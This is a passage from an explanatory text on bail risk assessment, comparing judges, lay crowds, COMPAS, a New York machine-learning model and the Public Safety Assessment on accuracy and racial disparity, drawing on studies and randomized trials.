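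The imprecision helped Black defendants because a judge with only a vague impression of someone falls back on the average risk for the group, which was low enough for release. In a simulation, the researchers removed racial bias by raising Black release rates, and the unwarranted disparity went from 4.7 points against Black defendants to 4.2 points against white defendants. When they also made the judges' impressions equally precise, the disparity was again against Black defendants, at 3.9 points. Because the causes interact, no fixed percentage of the disparity can be attributed to prejudice.

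### The outcome test and what it misses

Economists had an older test for racial bias, the outcome test, which Gary Becker proposed. If a judge holds everyone to the same standard, the riskiest white defendants she releases should be about as risky as the riskiest Black defendants she releases. If these "marginal" white defendants are rearrested more often than the marginal Black defendants, she has been applying a more lenient standard to white defendants.

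Marginal defendants are hard to identify. Comparing average rearrest rates among everyone a judge released can mislead, because a group with many very safe members will have a low average whatever standard she applies. *Racial Bias in Bail Decisions*, a 2017 working paper by Arnold, Dobbie and Yang, used the near-random assignment of defendants to judges in Miami and Philadelphia to isolate people whom a lenient judge would release and a strict one would detain. Release raised the chance of rearrest before the case ended by 24.6 percentage points for marginal white defendants and 4.9 points for marginal Black defendants. Simple averages from the same data suggested, if anything, bias against white defendants.

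Arnold, Dobbie and Yang think inaccurate stereotypes explain this better than hostility does. Black and white judges showed similar bias, though the estimates for each were very imprecise. Bias was greater among inexperienced part-time judges, who may rely more on snap impressions. In the New York study, however, newly appointed judges were less biased than their colleagues, which complicates that account.

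A judge can pass the outcome test and still produce a large unwarranted disparity. Suppose she can distinguish only two kinds of defendant, those with a 60 percent risk and those with a 20 percent risk, and she always detains the first kind and releases the second. In a group of 1,000 where half are high-risk, 600 people would stay out of trouble, and she detains 200 of them, or 33 percent. In another group of 1,000 where a quarter are high-risk, 700 would stay out of trouble, and she detains 100 of them, or 14 percent. She passes the outcome test because she applies the same standard to both groups, but people who would stay out of trouble are more than twice as likely to be detained if they are in the first group.

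The outcome test is therefore useful for finding out *why* a disparity exists, but a clean result does not rule one out.

### Experiments on judges

Court records rarely show what swayed a judge's decision. Psychologists have tried to find out by giving judges written cases, or vignettes, that are identical except for one detail. If judges who see different versions reach different decisions on average, the detail must have caused the difference.

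Dyevre and Shahvaroughi list many such experiments. Several found anchoring, in which judges shift their own figure towards a number they have just seen. Others found framing effects, in which judges decide differently on the same facts when the wording changes. Judges also neglected base rates, a serious weakness in a job that involves estimating uncommon events. These experiments show that judges make the same kinds of mistakes as other people, but they don't measure how often those mistakes change real bail decisions.

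Other research suggests that judges use much less information than they say they do. Dhami and Ayton (2001) ran an experiment on bail decisions and looked for the rule that best predicted each participant's choices. For 75.5 percent of participants, the best rule used only two factors and was "noncompensatory", meaning that other favourable facts could not outweigh the deciding factor. A judge following such a rule might detain anyone with a serious charge without considering a steady job or a perfect record of court attendance. Dhami later found the same pattern in the records of two British courts. In an American study from 1975, judges claimed to weigh the charge, criminal history, employment and local ties, but relied almost entirely on the prosecutor's recommendation.

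A judge who relied only on a defendant's age and number of prior convictions might predict reoffending quite well. Dressel and Farid, computer scientists at Dartmouth College, found that a formula using only those two factors could predict it as accurately as COMPAS. A judge who instead followed the prosecutor would be only as accurate as the prosecutor.

### Lay people against COMPAS

Dressel and Farid's main experiment, published in 2018, tested whether people with no legal training could match COMPAS. They took 1,000 defendants from the Broward County data that ProPublica had collected and wrote a short description of each, giving age, sex, current charge and criminal record. They recruited 400 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Each participant read 50 descriptions and predicted whether each defendant would reoffend within two years. After each answer,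 the participant learned whether it was right.

The average participant was right 62 percent of the time. When the researchers combined the 20 predictions for each defendant by majority vote, accuracy rose to 67 percent, compared with 65.2 percent for COMPAS, a difference that was not statistically significant. In *Court software may be no more accurate than web survey takers* (2018), Dartmouth's announcement of the results, Dressel says the findings call into question the use of these instruments in courtrooms.

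The crowd was no more even-handed than the software. Pacific Standard's *Does Big Data Belong in Courtrooms?* reports that both the crowd and COMPAS had false positive rates of close to 40 percent for Black defendants and below 30 percent for white defendants. The descriptions the crowd read did not mention race. When a second round included it, the crowd's accuracy barely changed, at 66.5 percent.

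The crowd and COMPAS were similarly accurate but agreed about only 69.2 percent of defendants. Together with their accuracy rates, this implies that both were right about roughly 507 of the 1,000 people and both wrong about 185. For the other 308, the prediction depended on whether the crowd or COMPAS made it.

Much of the publicity contrasted the few facts that participants saw with the 137 that COMPAS supposedly used. But the company, equivant, said in its *Official Response to Science Advances* that most of the 137 concern a defendant's needs and are not used to predict risk, so the contrast was less striking than it sounded.

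A bigger difficulty is that judges decide alone, so a defendant gets one person's judgment rather than the average of 20. Bansak (2018), in *Can nonexperts really emulate statistical learning methods?*, reanalysed the data and found that individual participants' accuracy ranged from 38 percent, worse than a coin toss, to 80 percent.

Bansak also checked calibration by treating the share of participants who predicted reoffending as a probability, so 18 out of 20 counted as 90 percent. The crowd was overconfident, with too many predictions near 0 and 100 percent. A simple logistic regression that used the same facts was better calibrated. Calibration matters because a court may want to detain only people above a certain risk, and it then needs the estimates to be accurate at that level.

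### Taking away the feedback

Bail judges rarely learn how their predictions turned out, and never so quickly. Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, repeated the experiment with 645 new participants and gave feedback to only some, chosen at random. They also added less common outcomes and asked for a probability instead of a yes or no. The results for the Broward County defendants were as follows.

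| | Any new arrest | New violent arrest |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 48% | 11% |
| People with feedback, accuracy | 64% | 83% |
| People without feedback, accuracy | 62% | 60% |
| COMPAS, accuracy | 65% | 89% |

The original result replicated for predictions of any new arrest. Removing feedback lowered people's accuracy by only two percentage points on those predictions, but by 23 points on predictions of violent arrests. Participants without feedback greatly overestimated the risk of violence, even though the researchers had repeatedly told them how rare it was. Those with feedback learned to answer "yes" less often.

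COMPAS's 89 percent accuracy is no better than predicting that nobody would be arrested for a violent crime. It did better than people mostly because people overestimated the risk. That error is still worrying for bail, where the outcome judges fear is usually rare and overestimating its likelihood means jailing people needlessly.

Ranking people by risk is a better test of skill, because always answering "no" does no better than chance. Lin and colleagues tested ranking with data on people on probation in a southwestern state, 9 percent of whom went back to prison. Some participants saw an "enriched" description covering ten factors, such as work and drug use, from an instrument called the Level of Service Inventory–Revised. The half of the probationers whom these participants rated riskiest included 58 percent of those who returned to prison, barely better than the 50 percent expected from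 chance. The half rated riskiest by the instrument included 74 percent, and the half rated riskiest by a statistical model the researchers built included 80 percent.

Participants did about as well with short descriptions as with longer ones, so the extra facts didn't confuse them. They failed to use the added information, while the model improved with it. Lin and colleagues suggest that courts could record judges' risk estimates and later tell the judges what happened. They expect this to reduce overestimation, but doubt it would improve how judges rank defendants by risk as much.

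### From survey-takers to judges

People answering an online survey are an imperfect stand-in for judges. As *The Impact of Algorithmic Risk Assessments on Human Predictions* (2021) points out, they make predictions, not decisions. Nobody goes to jail because of their answers, and they don't have to decide how much risk justifies detention. A judge who jails someone with a 30 percent risk may have estimated the risk accurately but be cautious.

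The descriptions also make the task easier than it is in court. Researchers had already picked out facts that help predict reoffending and presented them in the same form each time. Judges have to find those facts among police reports, lawyers' arguments and the defendant's manner, much of which may be irrelevant. Lin and colleagues therefore think even their enriched descriptions may make people seem more accurate than they would be in court. They cite several studies in which statistical instruments also predicted reoffending better than judges and correctional officers.

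But vignettes also leave out the useful details that only a judge sees, so they cannot show whether those details outweigh the distractions in real decisions.

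## A machine-learning model tested against New York City judges

In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2017), Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues compared a model with the real bail decisions of judges who could see everything in the courtroom. Using 758,027 cases from New York City, they estimated that a court following their model could have had 24.7 percent fewer missed court dates without jailing more people, or jailed 41.9 percent fewer people without more missed court dates. (The second figure is from the 2018 journal version; the draft has 41.8 and 42.0.) Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan, two of the researchers, also helped prove that the usual measures of fairness conflict.

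Other economists have since studied the same court records. They make more cautious claims about how many judges make mistakes, and their results on race are less favourable to the model.

### The data and the model

The records cover arrests from November 2008 to November 2013. Judges released 73.6 percent of the defendants. Of those released, 15.2 percent missed a court date and 25.8 percent were rearrested.

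The model predicted failure to appear, because New York law required bail judges to consider only that risk. Kleinberg and colleagues call this outcome "crime" for convenience, so their headline result of 24.7 percent less crime refers to missed court dates rather than offenses such as robbery or assault.

The model used about fifty facts about the defendant's current charge and criminal record, including earlier missed court dates. Its only demographic input was age, so it did not use race, ethnicity or sex.

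The model used gradient-boosted decision trees. A decision tree sorts people into groups with a series of yes-or-no questions and gives everyone in a group the same risk estimate. One small tree might give a 25 percent risk to anyone who has missed court before and 8 percent to everyone else. But people who have missed court and also have an open drug case might really have a 35 percent risk. The computer therefore fits a second small tree to the errors of the first, adds part of its correction to the estimate, fits a third tree to the remaining errors, and so on. Unlike a checklist, this method can find combinations of facts that matter more together than separately, without anyone specifying them in advance.

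With enough trees, a model can also fit chance patterns in the data that will not recur. To prevent this, the researchers divided their 443,751 training cases into five parts, built models of varying complexity on four parts and checked them on the fifth, rotating which part was held out. They chose the complexity that predicted best on the held-out cases, then tested the resulting model on another 110,938 cases.

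The tree-based model's AUC was 0.707, within the range for ordinary pretrial checklists. It did best at the extremes of risk. The model and a logistic regression each flagged the riskiest 1 percent of cases, and only 30.6 percent of the cases flagged by either were flagged by both. Among released defendants flagged only by the model, 54.4 percent missed court, compared with 40 percent of those flagged only by the regression. Overall, the model's gain over the judges was about 25 percent larger than the regression's, so the much simpler regression would have delivered roughly four-fifths of the benefit.

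### Why the AUC cannot settle the question

A model can have a good AUC and still be no better than a judge. Even a very accurate model could not improve on judges who already sorted defendants perfectly, while a poor model would help if judges decided by tossing a coin.

An initial look at the judges' decisions suggested room for improvement. The model gave the riskiest 1 percent of defendants an average risk of 62.6 percent, and judges released 48.5 percent of them. Of those released, 56.3 percent missed court and police rearrested 62.7 percent. These high rates suggest that the judges had no reassuring information about the people they released.

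This still doesn't prove that the judges misjudged the risk, because they might have accepted it knowingly. To show a mistake, researchers need to find that judges jailed safer people while releasing riskier ones, which requires estimating what the jailed people would have done if released.

This is the selective labels problem again, and here it affects only half of the comparison. Suppose a court replaces a judge's decisions with a model's. The change in missed court dates is

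missed dates among people the model would release and the judge jailed − missed dates among people the model would jail and the judge released

The court records contain the second quantity but not the first, because the first concerns people who were in jail. Kleinberg and colleagues used two designs, one that needs only the second quantity and another that has to estimate both.

### Contraction: jailing more of the people lenient judges released

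The first design, contraction, starts with the people whom lenient judges released and uses the model to choose which of them to jail. In an invented example, a lenient judge and a strict judge each hear 1,000 similar cases. The lenient judge releases 900 people, of whom 135 miss court. The strict judge releases 800, of whom 110 miss court.

The researchers then rank the lenient judge's 900 released defendants by predicted risk and imagine jailing the top 100. That brings the total jailed to 200, the same as under the strict judge. If court records show that 45 of the added 100 missed court, 90 missed dates remain, compared with 110 under the strict judge. Nobody has to guess what a jailed person would have done, because the researchers never imagine releasing anyone the lenient judge jailed.

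New York's shift system gives judges a near-random mix of cases, so Kleinberg and colleagues could compare judges who sat in the same courthouse in the same month and on the same day of the week. They sorted these judges into fifths by leniency. The most lenient fifth released 82.9 percent of defendants. The table shows how many more defendants the stricter judges jailed, how far missed court dates fell as a result, and what the model could have achieved instead.

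| Compared with the most lenient fifth | Judges' actual results | Model with the same extra jailing | Model with the same fall in missed dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second most lenient fifth | 6.6 points more jailing, 9.9% fewer missed dates | 20.1% fewer missed dates | 2.8 points more jailing |
| Average of the four stricter fifths | 13.0 points more jailing, 18.7% fewer missed dates | 32.9% fewer missed dates | 6.3 points more jailing |

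On average, the stricter judges could have achieved the same reduction by jailing about half as many additional people. The second most lenient fifth of judges could have drawn all their extra detainees from the riskiest 12 percent of defendants, but only a third came from that group, and the rest came from across the risk distribution. Kleinberg and colleagues suspect that irrelevant details sway judges, partly because a model trained only to imitate the judges' decisions did better than the judges.

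Contraction would be misleading if lenient judges were unusually good at reading people in court. The model would then start from a group that a skilled judge had already screened, and its results would partly reflect that judge's skill. To check, the researchers trained a model only on people released by the most lenient judges, then used it to predict the behaviour of people released by stricter judges. If the lenient judges had been unusually skilled, the predicted rates would have been too low, but they were close to the actual rates at every level of risk.

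### Re-ranking: deciding every case again

Contraction can only jail more people. The headline figures come from the second design, re-ranking, which orders all defendants by predicted risk and releases them, starting with the lowest risk, until the court reaches a chosen release rate. It therefore releases some people whom judges jailed.

For those people, Kleinberg and colleagues had to impute, or fill in, an outcome from the behaviour of released defendants with similar recorded facts. They did this with cases that had not been used to train the model, so that the model would not benefit from being checked against its own data.

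Imputation fails if judges jailed people for good reasons that the records leave out. Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of gang tattoos. If a tattoo were a strong sign of risk and judges jailed every young defendant who had one, none of the released young defendants would have tattoos, and their record would make the jailed ones look safer than they were. *Algorithmic Decision Making in the Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (2018) warns that estimates ignoring such unrecorded information may be badly biased. In its example, a defendant whose demeanour seems responsible may be more likely both to be released and to return to court.

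The researchers therefore also calculated a worst case. If the most lenient judges release 90 of 100 people with a predicted risk of 20 percent, the main estimate assumes that 20 of the 100 would miss court. The worst case assumes that 18 of the 90 (20 percent) and all ten of the others would miss court, for a total of 28. In effect, it assumes that the most lenient judges never jailed anyone needlessly. The results per 1,000 defendants were roughly as follows.

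| | Jailed | Released and missed court |
|---|---|---|
| Judges | 264 | 113 |
| Model, same number jailed | 264 | 85 |
| Model, same number of missed dates | 153 | 113 |
| Worst case, same number jailed | 264 | 97 |
| Worst case, same number of missed dates | 215 | 113 |

In the worst case, the reduction in missed court dates shrinks from 24.7 to about 14.4 percent, and the reduction in jailing from 41.9 to about 18.5 percent. The model still does better than the judges. The estimate for missed court dates shrinks less because most of that gain comes from jailing high-risk people whom judges had released, and what those people did is on record. The estimate for jailing depends more on how the jailed people would have behaved if released.

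### What else a judge might be trying to achieve

A model can also appear to beat a judge because it optimizes for only one of the judge's aims. Kleinberg and colleagues call this omitted payoff bias. A judge who cares mostly about violence might release a man likely to miss court but unlikely to hurt anyone, and jail a man with the opposite profile. A comparison that counted only missed court dates would make both decisions look like mistakes.

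In New York, a model trained to predict missed court dates also did better than judges on other outcomes, because the different risks tend to go together. With the same number of people in jail, it would have cut rearrests by 11.1 percent and rearrests for murder, rape or robbery by 13.3 percent. A model trained to predict the most serious violent crimes instead would have cut the rearrest rate for those crimes by 57.3 percent, from 1.4 to 0.6 percent, and still beaten the judges on missed court dates.

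The pattern was similar among people whom judges released on recognizance, with no bail to pay. In that group, 59.2 percent of the riskiest 1 percent missed court. The pattern therefore does not arise merely because judges misjudged how much bail people could afford, as when a judge sets bail expecting a risky defendant to stay in jail and his family finds the money. The results also changed little when the model had to match the city's release rate in each three-month period, so a full jail at certain times of year does not explain them.

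These checks cover only aims for which there are data. The records do not show whether a defendant had a job or children, and some judges may have considered both.

### A test that gives judges the benefit of the doubt

Rambachan (2024), in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, asks how much of the judges' behaviour could be explained by reasonable aims and private knowledge. In a 2022 draft of the paper, he points out that comparing a model with all judges pooled together requires the strong assumptions that all judges weigh jail against missed court dates in the same way, for every kind of defendant, and that they all have equally useful private information. His own test examines one judge at a time and drops these assumptions.

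In a hypothetical group of 100 defendants of the same race and age band, with similar records, the most lenient judges release 90, and 18 of those miss court. If all 100 had been released, at most 28 would have missed court, the 18 plus all ten who were jailed. A stricter judge with a similar 100 defendants releases 70, of whom 14 miss court. So at most 14 of the 30 people she jailed, or 47 percent, would have missed court.

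Now suppose she also releases people of the same race and age band who have worse records, and 55 percent of them miss court. If she had released everyone below some level of risk and jailed everyone above it, the people she released could not be riskier on average than those she jailed. No private knowledge can explain her choices. She could have reduced missed court dates by jailing some of the second group instead of some of the first.

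*Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data* (Rambachan and Ludwig, 2024) covers the 25 busiest judges, who heard 243,118 cases. Jens Ludwig also worked on the original study. Five to eight of the judges (20 to 32 percent) made systematic mistakes about the risk that defendants would miss court. The number depends on whether the test lets judges be more lenient or strict because of a defendant's race, age or type of charge, apart from how those factors affect risk. When the outcome also included rearrest, at least 64 percent of the judges made systematic mistakes.

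The original researchers had found that the model did better than each of the 25 busiest judges in their data. Rambachan's figure is lower, but some of the judges who passed his test may also have made mistakes, because it counts a judge as mistaken only if no private information and no permitted preference could explain the decisions.

The judges who failed reacted too little to differences in risk, treating defendants in the safest and riskiest fifths as more alike than they were. Every judge passed for defendants in the middle of the range. For most of the judges who failed, the largest errors involved Black defendants.

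Rambachan simulated replacing the error-prone judges' decisions only for the safest and riskiest defendants. He scored the results on missed court dates and needless detention, using the least favourable estimate the data allowed. The partial replacement never did worse than the judges and improved the score by up to 20 percent. Replacing all of these judges' decisions helped or hurt depending on how heavily he weighted needless detention, and at some weights it made the score up to 25 percent worse. The judges' decisions about medium-risk defendants may therefore contain useful information that the model lacks.

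One weakness of the test is its assumption that unrecorded facts affect a judge's decision only through risk. A single parent may be more likely to miss court but also suffer more from jail. A judge who releases her out of concern for her children could appear to have misjudged her risk. Rambachan and Ludwig acknowledge this and describe their results as a joint test of the judges' predictions and the researchers' assumptions about what judges value.

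### Who would be in jail

Kleinberg and colleagues also checked whether their unconstrained model would reduce missed court dates by jailing more Black and Hispanic people. About 82 percent of defendants belonged to one of these groups. They made up 88.9 percent of the people judges jailed and 90.1 percent of those the model would have jailed if it jailed the same share of defendants. Under the model, the Black share rose by a few percentage points and the Hispanic share fell slightly. The researchers consider these differences small given the random variation in their sample.

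They then tested three versions of the model with limits on whom it could jail. The first ranked people separately within each racial group and stopped jailing Black and Hispanic defendants once it reached the number of each that judges had jailed. It led to almost no more missed court dates than the model without limits. The second limited each group's share of jailed defendants to its share of all defendants, and the third used whichever of these two limits was lower. The last two versions brought the minority share of jailed defendants below the judges' level and kept most of the reduction in missed court dates.

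These limits use different cut-offs for different groups, even though race plays no part in the predictions, so a Black defendant and a white defendant with the same predicted risk could get different recommendations. The version that matches each group's share of defendants achieves statistical parity, the measure that does not account for risk. Whether the law would allow a court to do this is a separate question.

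None of these figures shows whether the model treats equally risky people equally.

### Unwarranted disparity in the model's recommendations

In *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms*, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2021) applied their measure of unwarranted disparity to a model of the same type, using the same New York cases and definition of misconduct as in their study of judges. They built the model from boosted trees, left out race, ethnicity and sex, and set the cut-off so that it would release 73 percent of defendants, as the city's judges did.

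To account for people who had been in jail, Arnold and colleagues again extended a trend across judges to a release rate of 100 percent. This time they measured the share of each judge's released defendants whom the model would also have released and who later committed misconduct.

The model recommended release for white defendants 10.4 percentage points more often than for Black defendants. The unwarranted gap, meaning the gap among people with the same misconduct potential, was 7.9 points, or 76 percent of the raw gap. An earlier draft of *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms* (2020) put the share at 77 percent and reported that the unwarranted gap grew as the model became more lenient, so using such a model to release more people could widen it.

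For the judges, the unwarranted disparity was 4.7 points out of a raw gap of 7.2. The model did worse, with an unwarranted disparity of 7.9 points at the same release rate of about 73 percent. Comparing unwarranted disparities as percentages of the raw gap can mislead. If a model had a raw gap of 4 points and an unwarranted disparity of 3.2, the unwarranted share would be 80 percent, higher than the judges', yet the model would treat equally risky people more equally.

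Almost all of its disadvantage is in one kind of decision. The model's figures in this table are rough calculations from Arnold and colleagues' published estimates.

| Share released | Judges: white | Judges: Black | Model: white | Model: Black |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Of those who would not commit misconduct | 86% | 82% | 85% | 83% |
| Of those who would | 59% | 53% | 65% | 49% |

Among people who would have attended court and not been rearrested, the model's racial gap in release rates was about 2 or 3 percentage points, which Arnold and colleagues could not distinguish from zero. It was slightly smaller than the judges' gap. The model's gap was larger among people who would have missed court or been rearrested, where it would release about two-thirds of white defendants and half of Black defendants. Its recommendations matched actual misconduct more closely for Black defendants than for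 white ones, so it more often failed to identify the white defendants who would miss court or be rearrested.

How bad this is depends on which errors matter most. Judged on needless jailing alone, the model and the judges differ little. But giving white defendants many more undeserved chances is also unequal treatment, and it would not show up in a measure of needless jailing.

Arnold and colleagues also tested a simpler formula, a regression inspired by a widely used pretrial instrument, and it still produced an unwarranted disparity of 6.7 points.

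The studies also classify race differently. The original study treated Hispanic defendants as a separate group, and no more than about 18 percent of defendants were neither Black nor Hispanic. Rambachan and Ludwig use the same records but include only white and Black defendants, and they count 270,704 as white. At least half of those people must therefore be Hispanic. Arnold and colleagues use the same two categories, so their gap is probably between Black defendants and a white group that includes Hispanic defendants.

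Their estimates also raise a doubt about the model's accuracy. They imply that 22.6 percent of all white defendants and 21.3 percent of all Black defendants would be released under the model and then commit misconduct, compared with 20.4 and 23.1 percent under the judges. The overall rate is about 22 percent either way, so the model would change how misconduct is divided between the groups without reducing it.

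This does not directly contradict the 24.7 percent figure, which covers only missed court dates and comes from a model trained to predict them. The extrapolated estimates also have a margin of error. But one possible explanation is that the people judges jailed were riskier than their records suggested, which imputation would miss. The contraction results do not have this weakness. The evidence that a model can identify risky people whom judges release is therefore stronger than the evidence that it can safely choose whom to let out of jail.

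### From the simulation to other courts

The simulated gains all assume that judges follow every recommendation. Kleinberg and colleagues assumed this because no judge in their data had seen the model's advice, so they could not estimate from the records how often judges would follow it. They do not propose letting a computer make the decision. Judges' overrides could make the real gains smaller or larger, and only a trial with real judges could determine which.

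Because New York's judges already had the six-item checklist, the comparison is between a new model and judges with an older, weaker tool.

The researchers repeated the re-ranking exercise with 151,461 felony defendants arrested between 1990 and 2009 in 40 large urban U.S. counties. Most of those counties let judges consider public safety, so the researchers counted both missed court dates and rearrests. The model could have reduced the combined rate by 18.8 percent with the same number of people in jail, or jailed 24.5 percent fewer people without raising that rate. The data did not include the judges' identities, so the researchers could not check the result with contraction.

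Since then, New York State has overhauled its bail rules, restricting in 2019 when judges can set bail. The city's judges also have a newer instrument that estimates how likely a person is to return to court, according to Data Collaborative for Justice's *Release Assessment Report* (2025). It recommends release on recognizance, recommends against it, or recommends considering all options. A model might not have the same advantage over judges working under the new rules.

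The result does not carry over to sentencing. A bail judge in New York could lawfully consider only one concern, and researchers could check the others most likely to have influenced her. Sentencing data do not measure how well a judge's decision serves aims other than preventing reoffending. A model that recommended shorter terms for older offenders because they rarely reoffend might reduce reoffending for the same total prison time, but a 60-year-old who had committed a serious assault could then serve less time than a 20-year-old who had committed a minor one. A judge who rejected the model's recommendations would look inaccurate in a test that counted only reoffending, even if she had predicted the risk in both cases perfectly.

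## Scores in use and language models tested against judges

The Access to Justice Lab at Harvard Law School has tested the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) on real bail decisions by randomly choosing whether the judge saw the score. In Dane County, Wisconsin, seeing the score changed some of the judges' decisions but had no measurable effect on missed court dates, new arrests or time in jail. In Utah, judges who saw it released more people. Whether that was an improvement depends on how harmful one thinks needless bail is.

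### The Dane County trial

From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, Dane County's court commissioners, who act as judges at first hearings, received the PSA in a random half of cases, as did the lawyers on both sides. It came with a recommendation from the county's decision-making framework. The commissioner then chose between cash bail and a "signature bond", the local name for release on recognizance.

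This choice does not fully determine who stays in jail. Some defendants pay their bail and leave, and others get a signature bond but stay in jail because another authority, such as the immigration service, has asked for them.

In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2025), Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues analysed 1,891 first arrests, about 40 percent of the cases in the trial. They count a signature bond as a false negative if the person is arrested again, and cash bail as a false positive if the person would not have been arrested again on a signature bond. Court records show the false negatives but not the false positives, another instance of the selective labels problem.

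Randomization gets around this problem when the question is whether judges do better with the score than without it. Suppose each half of a trial has 1,000 defendants, with these results:

| | Judge alone | Judge with score |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, new arrest (false negative) | 150 | 140 |
| Signature bond, no new arrest (true negative) | 550 | 535 |
| Cash bail | 300 | 325 |

People were split at random, so both halves should contain about the same number who would stay out of trouble on a signature bond. Nobody knows that number, but each of those people is either a true negative or a false positive. If the judges with the score have 15 fewer true negatives, they must have 15 more false positives. They also have 10 fewer false negatives, so they make five more errors overall.

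One may not want to count the two errors equally. If a false positive is ℓ times as bad as a false negative, the score changes the total cost by

change in false negatives − ℓ × change in true negatives

In the example this is −10 + 15ℓ, so the score does harm if ℓ is more than two-thirds and good if it is less.

The method assumes that the score affects defendants only through the judge's decision. This assumption would fail if being called "high risk" in court changed a defendant's behavior, though this seems unlikely to matter much.

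### What the score changed

Without the score, judges departed from what the PSA would have recommended in slightly more than 30 percent of cases. Seeing the score raised agreement by 5.6 percentage points. Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant change in false negatives, false positives or total errors, either overall or among white, non-white, male or female defendants.

The researchers describe these estimates as relatively precise, but a trial of this size could still miss a useful improvement. In the New York simulation, following the model in every case cut the share of defendants who missed court by 2.8 percentage points. An effect that small would be hard to detect in 1,891 cases, even if every judge had followed the recommendation.

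The full trial was about two and a half times as large, and it also found no benefit. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, January 2024) reported the final results. (The 2025 article used interim data, mainly to demonstrate its method.) Seeing the score moved judges' decisions in the direction it recommended. Judges gave a signature bond to 45 percent of defendants with a new-arrest score of 5 out of 6 when they saw the score, and to 58 percent when they did not. Bail of $500 or less accounted for most of the difference.

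These changes had no measurable effect on outcomes. Of the defendants whose judges had the score, 28 percent had a new arrest, compared with 27 percent of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The two groups also did not differ significantly in violent arrests, missed court dates, days in jail before the case ended or measures of racial fairness.

Griffin and colleagues offer two explanations, but say neither is certain. One is that the PSA did not distinguish risk well in Dane County, where people with high failure-to-appear scores missed court only modestly more often than people with low scores. The same scores distinguished risk much better in New Mexico.

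The other possible explanation is that bail made little difference to how people behaved. The researchers estimate that only about 5 percent of defendants would miss court or be arrested again if released on a signature bond but not if given, say, low cash bail. The other 95 percent would behave the same either way. If that is right, even a perfect score could not have helped much, because it could only improve a decision that had little effect on the outcome.

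A third possibility is that the trial understated the effect, because the same judges handled cases with and without the score and may have learned to guess it when it was missing. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) uses simulations based on the Dane County cases to explore how judges' responses to an experiment could change its results.

The memo *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance* (Clark-Bernhardt, 2019) announced in December 2019 that the county would print the PSA for all eligible defendants in custody from January 3, 2020. The researchers had not yet completed their two-year follow-up.

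### The score without the judge

Ben-Michael and colleagues also asked what would happen if the county followed every PSA recommendation. The trial did not test this, so they could calculate only a range of possible answers.

Suppose a court has 1,000 cases. Where the judge and the PSA agree, replacing the judge with the PSA changes nothing. In 200 cases, the PSA recommends cash bail but the judge gives a signature bond, and 50 of those people are arrested again. Following the PSA in those cases would avoid 50 false negatives but create 150 false positives, a net increase of 100 errors.

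In another 100 cases, the PSA recommends a signature bond but the judge sets cash bail. Court records can't show what these defendants would have done on a signature bond. If all of them would have been arrested again, following the PSA would add another 100 errors. If none would have, it would remove 100. So the PSA would make between 0 and 200 more errors than the judge. The range is narrower when the judge rarely sets bail against the PSA's advice. The researchers could narrow it further by combining the two halves of the trial, since judges sometimes released similar defendants in one half but not the other.

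In the real data, the PSA was harsher than the judges when they disagreed. Following it would have led to substantially more unnecessary cash bail overall, and especially among non-white and male defendants. The difference in false negatives was generally not significant.

Judges performed better overall than the PSA alone if a false positive was at least 1.78 times as bad as a false negative. Below that ratio, the data could not show which was better. The researchers never found the PSA alone to be better, even when they treated a false positive as only one-hundredth as bad as a false negative.

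The PSA alone also had a significantly higher total error rate than the judges for non-white defendants, while the comparison for white defendants was inconclusive. This is a reason for concern, but it doesn't establish that the PSA would have widened the gap between the groups. Each result compares the PSA with the judges within one group, and the inconclusive result for white defendants doesn't rule out a similar increase in errors.

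The comparison also mixes accuracy with strictness, because the researchers did not adjust the PSA's cut-offs to recommend cash bail as often as the judges set it. If Dane County had written a more lenient framework, the same scores would have led to fewer needless bail decisions, so the result counts more clearly against the county's recommendations than against the scores.

Ben-Michael and colleagues then looked for cases where judges would benefit from seeing the PSA. The best simple rule was to show it only when a defendant had the violence flag and relatively high scores for both missed court and new arrest. Even this rule would have lowered the error rate by only about one percentage point compared with never showing the PSA.

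### The Utah trial

The PSA had the opposite effect in Utah, where judges were harsher than it recommended. Imai and colleagues studied 9,855 first arrests in the four counties where judges decided without a hearing. Each defendant was randomly assigned to have a judge who saw the PSA or one who did not, and stayed in that group after any later arrest. The table shows what the judges decided and how many defendants were arrested again within two years. "Release" means the judge did not require cash bail. The shares for cases in which the PSA advised against release and the judge set bail were calculated by subtracting the other shares from the total.

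| PSA's recommendation and judge's decision | Share of cases, judge alone | Share of cases, judge with PSA | New arrest, judge alone | New arrest, judge with PSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSA for release, judge released | 13.3% | 18.0% | 9.8% | 11.8% |
| PSA for release, judge set bail | 52.7% | 46.1% | 14.0% | 14.8% |
| PSA against release, judge released | 5.0% | 5.6% | 17.4% | 15.9% |
| PSA against release, judge set bail | 29.0% | 30.3% | 23.1% | 23.9% |

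Judges released about 18 percent of all defendants without the PSA and about 24 percent with it. Nearly all of the increase came from defendants the PSA recommended releasing, but judges still set bail for most defendants with that recommendation.

The overall rate of new arrests was about 16 percent without the PSA and 17 percent with it, based on a rough calculation from the table. That difference is small enough to be chance. So the score led judges to release more people without a clear increase in arrests, though the trial can't rule out a small one.

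When the PSA recommended release, people given cash bail had more new arrests than people the judge released. The judges may have spotted warning signs in the arresting officer's statement, or bail itself may have made some people more likely to be arrested again. The table therefore doesn't show whether the judge's decision or the PSA's recommendation was right when the two differed.

### What a triage score would add

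A risk score estimates what a defendant will do if released, but not what the same defendant would do if the judge set bail, so it can't show whether bail would help. Imai and colleagues propose a "triage score" that is based on both outcomes. They divide defendants into four types according to whether a defendant would be arrested again under each decision.

In this invented example, groups A and B each have 100 defendants.

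| Type | If released | With cash bail | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | No new arrest | No new arrest | 70 | 65 |
| Preventable | New arrest | No new arrest | 25 | 2 |
| Backlash | No new arrest | New arrest | 0 | 5 |
| Hopeless | New arrest | New arrest | 5 | 28 |

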